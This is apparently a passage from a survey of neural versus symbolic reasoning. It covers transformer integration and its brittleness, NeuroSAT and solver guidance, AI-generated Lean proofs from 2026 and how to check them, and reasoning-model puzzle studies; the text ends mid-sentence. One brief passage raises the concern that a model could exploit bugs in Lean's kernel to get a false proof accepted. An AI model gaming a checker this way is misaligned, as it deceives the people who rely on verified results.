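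Other choices also favored the transformer. Mathematica can give answers in terms of special functions (named functions outside the elementary ones), as it does when integrating $\log(1-x)/x$. Lample and Charton counted such answers as failures, and their own system did not have to consider them. Davis thinks this matters most for differential equations, where special functions greatly enlarge the search. The test also contained no problems that depend on simplifying first, such as integrating $\sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})$, which always equals 1. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and could not have solved these. It also could not be expected to integrate $1/(x^2+a^2)$, since no training problem contained a letter other than $x$.

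Lample and Charton had themselves measured how much the generator matters by training on one kind of problem and testing on another. The next table gives their results in per cent, first for the top answer and then, in brackets, for 50 checked candidates.

| | Forward problems | Backward problems |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 100, by construction | 30 |
| Transformer trained on forward pairs | 93.6 (96.2) | 10.9 (17.2) |
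| Transformer trained on backward pairs | 18.9 (27.5) | 98.4 (99.7) |
| Transformer trained on all three kinds | 89.1 (94.3) | 98.1 (99.7) |

The transformer trained on backward pairs failed on simple functions like $x^5 \sin x$. Because of how its training pairs were generated, it had learned the shortcut that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is true of backward problems but usually false of forward ones.

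Lample and Charton argue that the drop only looks like a failure to generalise, since mixing the training data nearly removes it. The last row supports them for these generators. But developers can add the missing kind of problem only when they know what it is, and BERT, trained on both SimpleLogic samplers, still generalised poorly to a third.

SymPy would have outscored every transformer in the table if the comparison had used forward problems, but on backward problems it scores almost 70 points below the best of them. Neither result is much evidence of which is better at integration in general.

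### Giving an answer and giving up

A problem set in which every function has an elementary integral also hides a difference in how the systems fail. When Mathematica cannot find an integral, it normally returns no solution or runs out of time, while the transformer always produces an output. Davis gives the example of slightly changing a backward problem. The new function almost certainly has no elementary integral, yet the transformer still produces a formula, which must then be wrong.

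If only 100 of 1,000 random integrands have an elementary integral, and both systems do as well on those 100 as they did in the contest, Mathematica would give 84 right answers and leave the other 916 problems open. The transformer's top answers would be right 98 times and wrong 902 times. The transformer finds more solutions, but a user who picks one of its answers at random has less than a 10% chance of getting a correct formula, while almost any formula from Mathematica is correct. In logical terms, Mathematica behaves like a sound but incomplete program.

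The comparison changes if SymPy checks each of the transformer's answers and suppresses those that fail. The combined system then also returns 98 solutions and leaves 902 problems open, which beats Mathematica without any loss of reliability, though the reliability would come entirely from the symbolic part. Davis accepts that such a system is possible, but notes that the check would often have to compare two very complicated expressions, which would require a powerful simplifier.

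The 2019 scores do not separate wrong answers from missing ones. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) criticize this in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, because the commercial systems sometimes timed out but only the transformers gave incorrect answers.

### Integrating 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴²

Davis's review contained arguments but no new experiments. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the model that Lample and Charton had released, which was trained on all three kinds of problem. With ten candidate answers per problem, it solved between 95.6% and 99.6% of its original test problems.

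The first tests used functions from the start of a calculus course. The integral of $kx^{42}$ is $\frac{k}{43}x^{43}$ for every number $k$. The model's top answer was correct for $26x^{42}$, but for $88x^{42}$ it was $8x^{43}$, and for $53x^{42}$ it was $(x^{44}+x)/x$, which equals $x^{43}+1$ and has the derivative $43x^{42}$. A program that applies the rule would be correct for every coefficient.

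Welleck and colleagues tested each type of function with up to 1,000 random choices of coefficient from 0 to 100. They also added together functions that the model could integrate separately, which should cause no difficulty because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. These are some of the failure rates in per cent:

| Problem | Top answer wrong | None of 10 candidates right | None of 50 candidates right |
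|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 \ln(k_2 x)$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $k x^{42}$ | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| $k_1 e^{k_2 x}$ | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| $k_1 \cos(k_2 x)$ | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Sum of two powers of $x$ that it solves separately | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Sum of two held-out problems that it solves separately | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum of four held-out problems that it solves separately | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

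The model never failed on $k_1 \ln(k_2 x)$, which only requires copying the coefficients into a template, or on $kx$, which requires dividing by 2. Integrating $kx^{42}$ requires dividing by 43, and the exponential and the cosine require dividing $k_1$ by $k_2$, which vary from problem to problem. On these, the model usually produced the right kind of function with the wrong coefficient. It could also fail on constants. It integrated −136 as $x^2 - x(x+130) + 2x$, which simplifies to $-128x$ instead of $-136x$.

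Unfamiliar numbers explain some of these failures but not all. In a sample of the training data, 99.4% of the positive whole numbers were between 1 and 100, so 88 was well within the usual range. The sums of powers are a harder test because their exponents go up to 1,000. The model integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ correctly, then gave $\frac{1}{205}x^{205}$ for the integral of their sum. But it also often fails on sums of held-out problems, where unfamiliar numbers are not the explanation. Davis had pointed out that the generators would never combine a typical forward problem with a typical backward one in a sum, so the 2019 test could not measure how the system handled such sums.

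Trying more candidates helps a lot in some rows, and for $kx^{42}$ a correct answer was always among the 50. But the network's probabilities do not indicate when it is wrong. On the exponential functions, Welleck and colleagues examined 500 candidates per problem. When none was right, the network gave its top candidate an average probability of 0.94, slightly more than the 0.92 when at least one was right. Answering only when the probability is high would therefore not make the network abstain when it is wrong, so an outside check is necessary.

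Welleck and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and even wrote a search program that altered problems until the model failed, so their failure rates are no more typical of integration as a whole than the 98.4% was. But their first tests used simple functions that people often type into such systems. The results are strong evidence that the network does not apply the rules of integration, at least not reliably, even though it solves problems that programs applying those rules cannot.

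### What survives of the claim

Moreno Arcas (2026) reran the released model in *Func-JEPA*, a study of a different neural system. Func-JEPA represents each function as a list of numbers, predicts the list that represents its integral, and turns that list back into a formula, which SymPy must verify. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved. The 2019 transformer had ten candidates for each problem.

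| Source of the problems | 2019 transformer | Func-JEPA | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Func-JEPA's own generator | 68.7 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Derivatives of random expressions | 99.3 | 44.3 | 71.8 |
| The 2019 backward test set | 98.5 | 24.0 | not tested |
| MIT Integration Bee, a student contest | 56.5 | 35.9 | not tested |
| Test suite of Rubi, a rule-based integrator | 28.0 | 16.5 | not tested |

The second row reproduces the transformer's advantage on long derivatives against a later version of SymPy. Davis had proposed the narrower claim that the transformer outperforms Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complex functions of $x$ whose integral is a much smaller elementary function with small whole numbers. That claim holds, although Moreno Arcas did not rerun Mathematica. Lample and Charton also found that a transformer trained only on problems that SymPy had solved could integrate some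 functions that SymPy could not. The general claim that the transformer is better at integration does not hold, since it solves only two thirds of the problems in the first row, many of which have larger coefficients than those it trained on.

The table also shows why a comparison between a neural and a symbolic system depends so much on who writes the problems. Both neural systems do best on problems like those they trained on, and SymPy's score changes by almost 30 points between the first two rows. A generator that works backwards from solutions produces only solvable problems, and one that relies on a solver produces only problems that solver can do. Both methods make it easy to produce an answer key, but they also determine which system the test favors, even if the designers don't intend it. Something similar happened in the comparison with RDFox, where Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz kept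 only the most common classes and relations so that their network would have enough training data.

Problems from outside sources reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. Moreno Arcas kept only problems that Func-JEPA can represent, which left 92 of the 322 from the MIT contest and about one in 58 of those examined from Rubi's suite. Rubi is itself a symbolic program, and its developers had their own reasons for including each problem in the suite. A table like this one, which gives a separate score for each source, is therefore more informative than a single average or a single winner.

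### Leaving the mathematics to the symbolic program

Most later work on integration uses a network to choose what to try and a symbolic program to do the calculation, instead of trying to replace the computer algebra system with a network.

In *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024), a small transformer reads the current expression at each step and proposes a part of it to change, a rule to apply, such as substitution, and the details the rule needs. A symbolic engine applies the rule if it is valid there and otherwise leaves the expression unchanged. The search continues until no integral sign remains. As with SIP-BART on SimpleLogic problems, a bad proposal can waste time but cannot introduce a false step. In AlphaIntegrator the engine also determines when the problem is solved, so the network cannot add an error to the final answer.

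The transformer was trained on steps from SymPy's step-by-step integrator. It solved 87.3% of 10,000 new problems, compared with 83.3% for that integrator, and explored about half as many expressions per solution. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, solved 65.5% of a sample. It often chose a suitable method but then made a sign or arithmetic error.

AlphaIntegrator was much less brittle on the problems of Welleck and colleagues. It failed on 0.4% of the $kx^{42}$ problems and none of the cosines, where the 2019 model with ten candidates had failed on 6.1% and 20.7%. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the coefficients went up to 50 in AlphaIntegrator's test and 100 in the earlier one. But most of the difference is probably because AlphaIntegrator's network only has to recognise that a rule applies, and the engine does the division.

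Barket and colleagues use networks in a still more limited role, inside Maple. Maple has 13 integration methods and tries them in a fixed order, skipping some after simple checks. Every method that succeeds gives a correct answer, but some answers are far longer than others. For $r^2\cos^2 x + r^2\sin^2 x$, Maple's usual order gives a sum of several sine and cosine terms, while a better choice of method gives $r^2x$. The networks predict which methods will succeed and rank them by how simple the result will be. Maple then does the integration, so a wrong prediction can only waste time or lead to a less simple answer.

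They trained on a million problems from six generators, including Lample and Charton's three. They designed the newer ones to correct biases in the originals, such as the mismatch in length between problem and solution. One of these runs the Risch algorithm on an expression with unknown coefficients, then chooses coefficients that make the integral exist. The best network picked the best method for nearly 90% of new problems from the generators. It picked the best method for 73% of 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite, which includes users' queries and bug reports. For 80.4% of the suite, its choice gave an answer within 10% of the simplest, 17.3 percentage points better than Maple's fixed order of methods. The suite is a harder test for the network than for Maple, whose developers have used it for years.

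None of the six generators produces problems containing letters that stand for constants, like the $a$ in Davis's $1/(x^2+a^2)$. Such problems made up 57% of those in the test suite on which the network chose badly.

General-purpose language models have also improved at integration, with symbolic programs checking their answers. The MIT Integration Bee's qualifying exam has 20 problems, and according to *RLSR* (2025) most participants score between 15% and 30%. A language model trained on synthetic integrals in *LADDER* (2025) missed two questions on the 2025 exam. In *RLSR*'s experiments, the model writes its answers in SymPy's format during training so that a program can verify them. Differentiation cannot check a definite integral, whose value is a number, so *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025) supplies the answers to its 317 graduate-level problems, each as both a formula and a number.

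The original method, where a transformer writes the whole solution at once, has since been applied to problems on which symbolic programs are less effective. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025) lists the discovery of Lyapunov functions among the method's later uses. These formulas prove that a changing system, such as a pendulum with friction, settles down instead of running out of control.

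## Satisfiability and formal proof: answers that can be checked

Differentiating an integral shows whether it is right, and some logic problems also have answers that a simple program can check. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let $a$ mean that Ann comes to a party and $b$ that Bob does. The problem

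$$(a \vee b) \wedge (\neg a \vee b) \wedge b$$

has three clauses: Ann or Bob comes, Bob comes if Ann does, and Bob comes. Making $b$ true satisfies all three. The assignment "$a$ false, $b$ true" is therefore a certificate that the problem is satisfiable, and a program can check it in one pass through the clauses.

If the last clause is $\neg b$ instead, no assignment works, and checking one assignment is not enough to prove it. Checking all four is enough, but a problem with 40 variables has more than a trillion assignments. Resolution can give a shorter proof. It combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation. From $a \vee b$ and $\neg a \vee b$ it derives $b$. From $b$ and $\neg b$ it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Resolution proofs can still be extremely long, and most complexity theorists expect that no proof system has short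 proofs for every unsatisfiable problem.

Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion are jointly unsatisfiable. The first two clauses therefore entail that Bob comes, and the resolution steps prove it. A satisfying assignment would have been a counterexample to the entailment. So a program that only finds satisfying assignments can show that an entailment fails but cannot prove that one holds.

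### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, wanted to find out how far neural networks are capable of precise logical reasoning. Their network, NeuroSAT, works on a diagram that has a point for every literal and every clause, with a line from each literal to the clauses that contain it:

1. Every literal starts with the same list of 128 numbers, and every clause starts with another.
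2. Each clause adds up messages computed from its literals' lists and updates its own list.
3. Each literal updates its list using messages from its clauses and the current list of its own negation.
4. After 26 rounds of steps 2 and 3, a small network turns each literal's list into a number, called a vote. The average vote gives the answer, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

The network trained on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, and its only feedback was whether each problem was satisfiable. To create the problems, a generator adds random clauses until MiniSat, a conventional solver, finds that the problem has become unsatisfiable. It then makes a second problem by negating one literal in the last clause. The second problem is always satisfiable because the assignments that satisfied the earlier clauses made every literal in the last clause false, so negating one makes the clause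 true. The two versions of the party problem also differ by one negated literal.

Both problems in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses, so a model cannot use these counts to tell them apart. On SimpleLogic, by contrast, BERT could use the number of rules to predict answers. An LSTM that Selsam and colleagues trained on the same kind of paired data never got above 50%, even on its training set.

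On new problems with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, NeuroSAT's accuracy was 85%. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable problems and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Given equal numbers of each, about 5% of its "satisfiable" answers and 22% of its "unsatisfiable" answers would be wrong. "Satisfiable" is more reliable because the network usually gives that answer only after finding a satisfying assignment. For the first several rounds, nearly all the votes weakly favor "unsatisfiable". If the network finds a solution, the votes switch within a few rounds to a confident "satisfiable". Otherwise they stay weak for as long as it runs.

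Selsam and colleagues could usually read the solution from the literals' lists. After the switch, the lists form two clusters, one for literals that are true in the solution and one for those that are false. It is not known which cluster is which, so an ordinary program tries both. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable problems. The program checks each assignment against the clauses, so these answers are certain however the network arrived at them.

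The network also solved some problems outside its training range. It solved 25% of satisfiable problems with 200 variables when it ran for four times as many rounds as in training, but under 10% with the original number of rounds. Since many search problems can be rewritten as SAT, Selsam and colleagues tested it on 4,888 satisfiable problems about small graphs, such as coloring the points so that connected ones differ, and it solved 85% of them. These results are good evidence that training produced a search procedure and not just a classifier.

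Selsam and colleagues concluded that their work "definitively established that neural networks can learn to perform discrete search". But they called NeuroSAT vastly less reliable as a solver than the best existing programs and saw no obvious way for it to overtake them. Conventional solvers have handled practical problems with millions of variables, and one of them, MiniSat, supplied the correct answers for NeuroSAT's problems.

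### The difficulty of "unsatisfiable"

An answer of "unsatisfiable" from NeuroSAT means only that it has not found a solution. Selsam and colleagues trained a second version on problems made unsatisfiable by one of three small contradictions planted among the clauses. It reached 100% accuracy, and they could usually read the literals in the contradiction from its lists. But they warned that it was probably memorizing the three patterns, and they saw no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability.

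These networks also have a limit that training cannot remove. Suppose six people each wear a red or a blue hat, and neighbors must wear different colors. The colors can alternate around one round table for six, but no arrangement works at two tables for three, because two of any three people must wear the same color. As a SAT problem, each person has a variable for "wears red", and each pair of neighbors has two clauses, one requiring that at least one of them wears red and the other that at least one does not. Both seating plans have six variables and twelve clauses, with two literals in every clause and every literal in two clauses.

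NeuroSAT starts every literal with the same list, so in the first round every clause receives the same messages, and then so does every literal. The same happens in every later round, so the literals' lists stay identical and the network gives the same output for both seating plans. It must be wrong about one of them, whatever its parameters. Random starting lists would make the literals differ, but the answer could then vary from run to run. Randomly generated problems rarely have such symmetry, so this does not explain NeuroSAT's errors on them.

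*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared several such networks on seven kinds of generated problem. NeuroSAT scored 96.0% on pairs from its own generator with 10 to 40 variables and 78.0% on pairs with 40 to 200. It scored 99.8% on medium-sized problems of another kind, which ask for a small set of points that touches every line of a graph. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on the larger pairs to the two problems in each pair differing by a single literal.

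They also compared the networks' behavior with that of conventional solvers. The networks learned something like greedy local search, which starts from a guess and keeps changing variables to satisfy more clauses. They had trouble learning to backtrack, which means undoing a choice that leads to a contradiction. Local search can find a satisfying assignment, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) builds this kind of search into the network, which proposes an assignment at each step and receives a measure of how badly that assignment fails.

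### Exact solvers with neural guidance

The leading conventional solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. For one of the tables with three people, $x$, $y$ and $z$, such a solver might guess that $x$ wears red. Then $y$ and $z$ must both wear blue, which is a conflict because they are neighbors. The solver undoes the guess and records a new clause, $\neg x$. Now $x$ wears blue, so $y$ and $z$ must both wear red, which is another conflict. This time no guess is left to undo, so the problem is unsatisfiable. Every recorded clause follows from earlier ones, so the list amounts to a proof.

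A network can suggest the guesses without affecting the correctness of the result. In *NeuroBack*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the values of variables that take the same value in every satisfying assignment. The network runs once, before the search starts, and its predictions for all the variables become the solver's initial guesses. With these guesses, Kissat, a leading solver, solved 5.2% more problems from the 2022 SAT competition. The training data included competition problems only up to 2021. An earlier system, NeuroCore, also helped two older solvers, but it ran its network repeatedly during the search, and its experiments needed 20 graphics processors.

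The gains are modest but easier to interpret than most comparisons of networks, because the competition's problems did not come from the network's own generator. The competition also runs all solvers on the same machines with the same time limit per problem. In the main track, a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must write a proof, which a separate program checks. The comparison of NeTS with RDFox met none of these conditions.

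### Proofs in Lean

Leonardo de Moura, one of NeuroSAT's designers, had introduced Lean in 2013. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. It covers far more than SAT, including most of mathematics. A small component called the kernel checks every proof down to the basic rules of logic. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

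A language model can write Lean proofs in a loop:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. The model writes a proof.
3. Lean tries to compile it, and the kernel checks the result. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message.
4. The model revises the proof and tries again.

The loop ends when Lean accepts the code with no extra axioms and no "sorry", a keyword that marks a gap in a proof. As with SIP-BART on SimpleLogic and AlphaIntegrator on integrals, a network proposes steps and an exact program checks whether they are valid.

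Proofs in Lean used to take people years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines in older proof assistants. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In March 2026 the company formalized the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, initially in about 500,000 lines. In September an Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with access to a leading AI model check papers this way.

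### Four questions about a checked proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has verified a theorem.

The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false and cannot be proved, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Errors like this are harder to find when a statement depends on long definitions. In Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He argues that the best evidence that the statement is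 right is that the system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a misstated theorem is often false, but a mistake could also make a theorem easier to prove.

The second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores. The third question is whether the code proves the intended statement.

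The fourth is whether the kernel is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that a model would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Mathematicians can reduce the risk by running a proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent.

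### The AI proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with the language model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied it.

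A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on all four points. The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and another formally verified checker.

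The year's other large results have different combinations of checks:

| Result | What a program checked | What mathematicians checked or still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (known proof) | The whole proof, in Lean | They had already accepted the original proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (known proof) | The whole proof, in Lean | They had already accepted the original proof |
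| Classification of finite simple groups (known theorem) | The whole proof, in Lean | The definitions in the Lean statement still need careful reading |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (new) | A Lean proof of the theorem | The written proof, which differs from the Lean one |
| OpenAI's October collection (new) | Complete Lean proofs for 42% | Most other proofs, and whether the Lean statements match |
| Riemann hypothesis (new) | The whole proof, in Lean and several other checkers | Experts vetted the statement, but the argument remains to be understood |

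The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that their solutions can develop a singularity in finite time, with a written version and a Lean version. A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved.

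OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. This is consistent with Lean catching such mistakes, but three cases are few. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

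### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem can leave the written proof unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave a language model a false proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x = 0$. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem although the proof it was supposed to check was wrong.

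Bastounis and colleagues found similar, subtler mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order $m$ using another function's derivatives up to order $m+4$. The corresponding Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order $m+5$, so it proves something weaker, by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. They argue that readers should review the written proof as they would any other.

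### How the proof was found

A checked proof fully meets the logician's standard because its conclusion follows from the axioms and every step preserves truth. Accuracy scores on bAbI, CLEVR or SimpleLogic could not establish that. A proof of millions of lines is also much stronger evidence of ability than a yes-or-no answer, because a model cannot produce such a proof by luck or by counting the rules in a problem.

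But the kernel checks only the finished proof, so a Lean certificate does not show how the proof was produced. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes only ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the October release, so for most of those results outsiders cannot tell what the model tried or discarded.

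A certificate also doesn't show how often the model fails. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. Full solutions to 63% of 372 would be about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. That rate is extraordinary for open research problems, but it measures the whole system of model, repeated attempts and checks. When Lean rejects an attempt, it also shows the model where the error is, so the model gets some of the steps right with Lean's help. Measuring the model's own contribution would require different figures, such as how many of its first attempts compile and how many of its written proofs are correct without a checker's corrections.

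## Language models that write out their steps

The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but nothing checks most of the reasoning traces that language models write before they answer. These traces are easiest to judge on problems that need a long sequence of correct steps, because a program can then find the first wrong step.

### From prompting to training

Chain-of-thought prompting needed no new training, whereas reasoning models learn during training to write long traces. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published a description of its training. The main stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less probable according to a score:

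1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition problem with a numerical answer.
2. It writes several traces, each ending in an answer.
3. The program compares each answer with the correct one.
4. The training procedure changes the parameters so that traces with right answers become more probable and the others less probable.

The score depends only on the final answer, so a trace with two errors that cancel out scores the same as a valid derivation.

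Standard benchmarks make it hard to tell how much this training adds. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared models that write long traces with versions that do not. Each version could write the same total number of tokens (words and word fragments), and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On 500 competition problems, the two kinds of model scored about the same. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, the trace-writing models scored higher, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. But the models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while people scored higher, so the models may have trained on some of the 2024 questions.

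Some of the same researchers had looked for memorized questions a year earlier in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and up to 65% worse when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. A valid method does not depend on the particular numbers, as Welleck and colleagues had also argued when a transformer integrated $26x^{42}$ but not $88x^{42}$.

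These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, models proved new theorems, which they could not have done by recalling memorized answers because no training text contained the proofs. Researchers have since switched from changing the numbers in problems to making the problems longer.

### Models that only continue text

A language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next token of web pages, books and computer code. A model with only this training is a base model. Further training on instructions and good responses teaches it to answer users. Many studies of "reasoning" in language models have tested base models, partly because their internal workings are easier to compare.

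Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a mistake, because a base model's training rewards likely text, not correct text. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong. A base model can therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A scoring program that reads only the "C" would record a reasoning error.

Their main example uses two patterns that other researchers have found inside such models. One favors a name that has appeared only once in the text over a name that has appeared twice. The other copies whatever followed a word the last time it occurred. Take this prompt:

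- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,

The first pattern picks "Sam", the second adds "made dinner", and the result is a valid conclusion. But the same two patterns also complete an invalid argument:

- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

Here they produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam may make dinner every day.

Chan and colleagues generated 7,600 prompts of each form and gave them to 13 base models. Most models produced the predicted sentence for most prompts of both forms. A few did so less often on the invalid form, mainly because they garbled the sentence, for instance by mixing up lunch and dinner. Someone who tested only the valid form would have found high accuracy and might have concluded that the models had learned the rule. The experiment shows that right answers on valid arguments are no evidence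 that these models distinguish valid from invalid ones, though it does not establish that the two patterns caused the outputs.

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should test models trained to answer questions, because these models' mistakes are better evidence of inability than those of base models. They accept that base models' scores can help developers predict how good a model will be after further training, and that the boundary between the two kinds of model is blurred, since developers often mix question-and-answer data into pretraining. They take no position on whether any language model truly reasons.

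### Puzzles of adjustable size

The best-known dispute about reasoning models concerns puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, taking one top disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move $n$ discs, the player moves the upper $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its goal, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

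$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } T(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Three discs take 7 moves, and ten discs take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the work without changing the method.

Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle and three others. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color. In river crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator executed every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. This test is much stricter than a yes-or-no question, and the answer is a derivation that a program can check step by step.

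The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its trace, DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart without long traces, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each answered 25 times per puzzle size. The trace-writing models showed roughly this pattern:

| Puzzle | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ discs | $2^n - 1$ | 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping, $n$ of each color | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
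| River crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks world | grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks | about 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, models without traces did as well or better with fewer tokens. Traces helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on large ones. The traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder but shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

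Solution length does not explain the differences in accuracy between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on the river crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seldom trained on larger river crossings because these are rarer on the web. They conclude that the models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity. By reasoning they mean understanding a problem, exploring possible solutions and carrying out the steps.

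### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. The clearest objection was that some puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never cross in a boat that holds three, so a model that recognized this would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but they point out that the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

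A second objection was that long answers do not fit within the output limit. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. Full answers to the largest puzzles in the original study would therefore not fit, and the revised version drops everything above twelve discs. The limit does not explain failures at eight discs, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens and the first illegal move came at around the 40th or 50th of 255.

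Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit but argues that models stop by choice. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A later experiment supports this for some models. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve discs. They used a panel of language models to separate the failures in which a trace declared the task too long from those in which the model tried and got it wrong:

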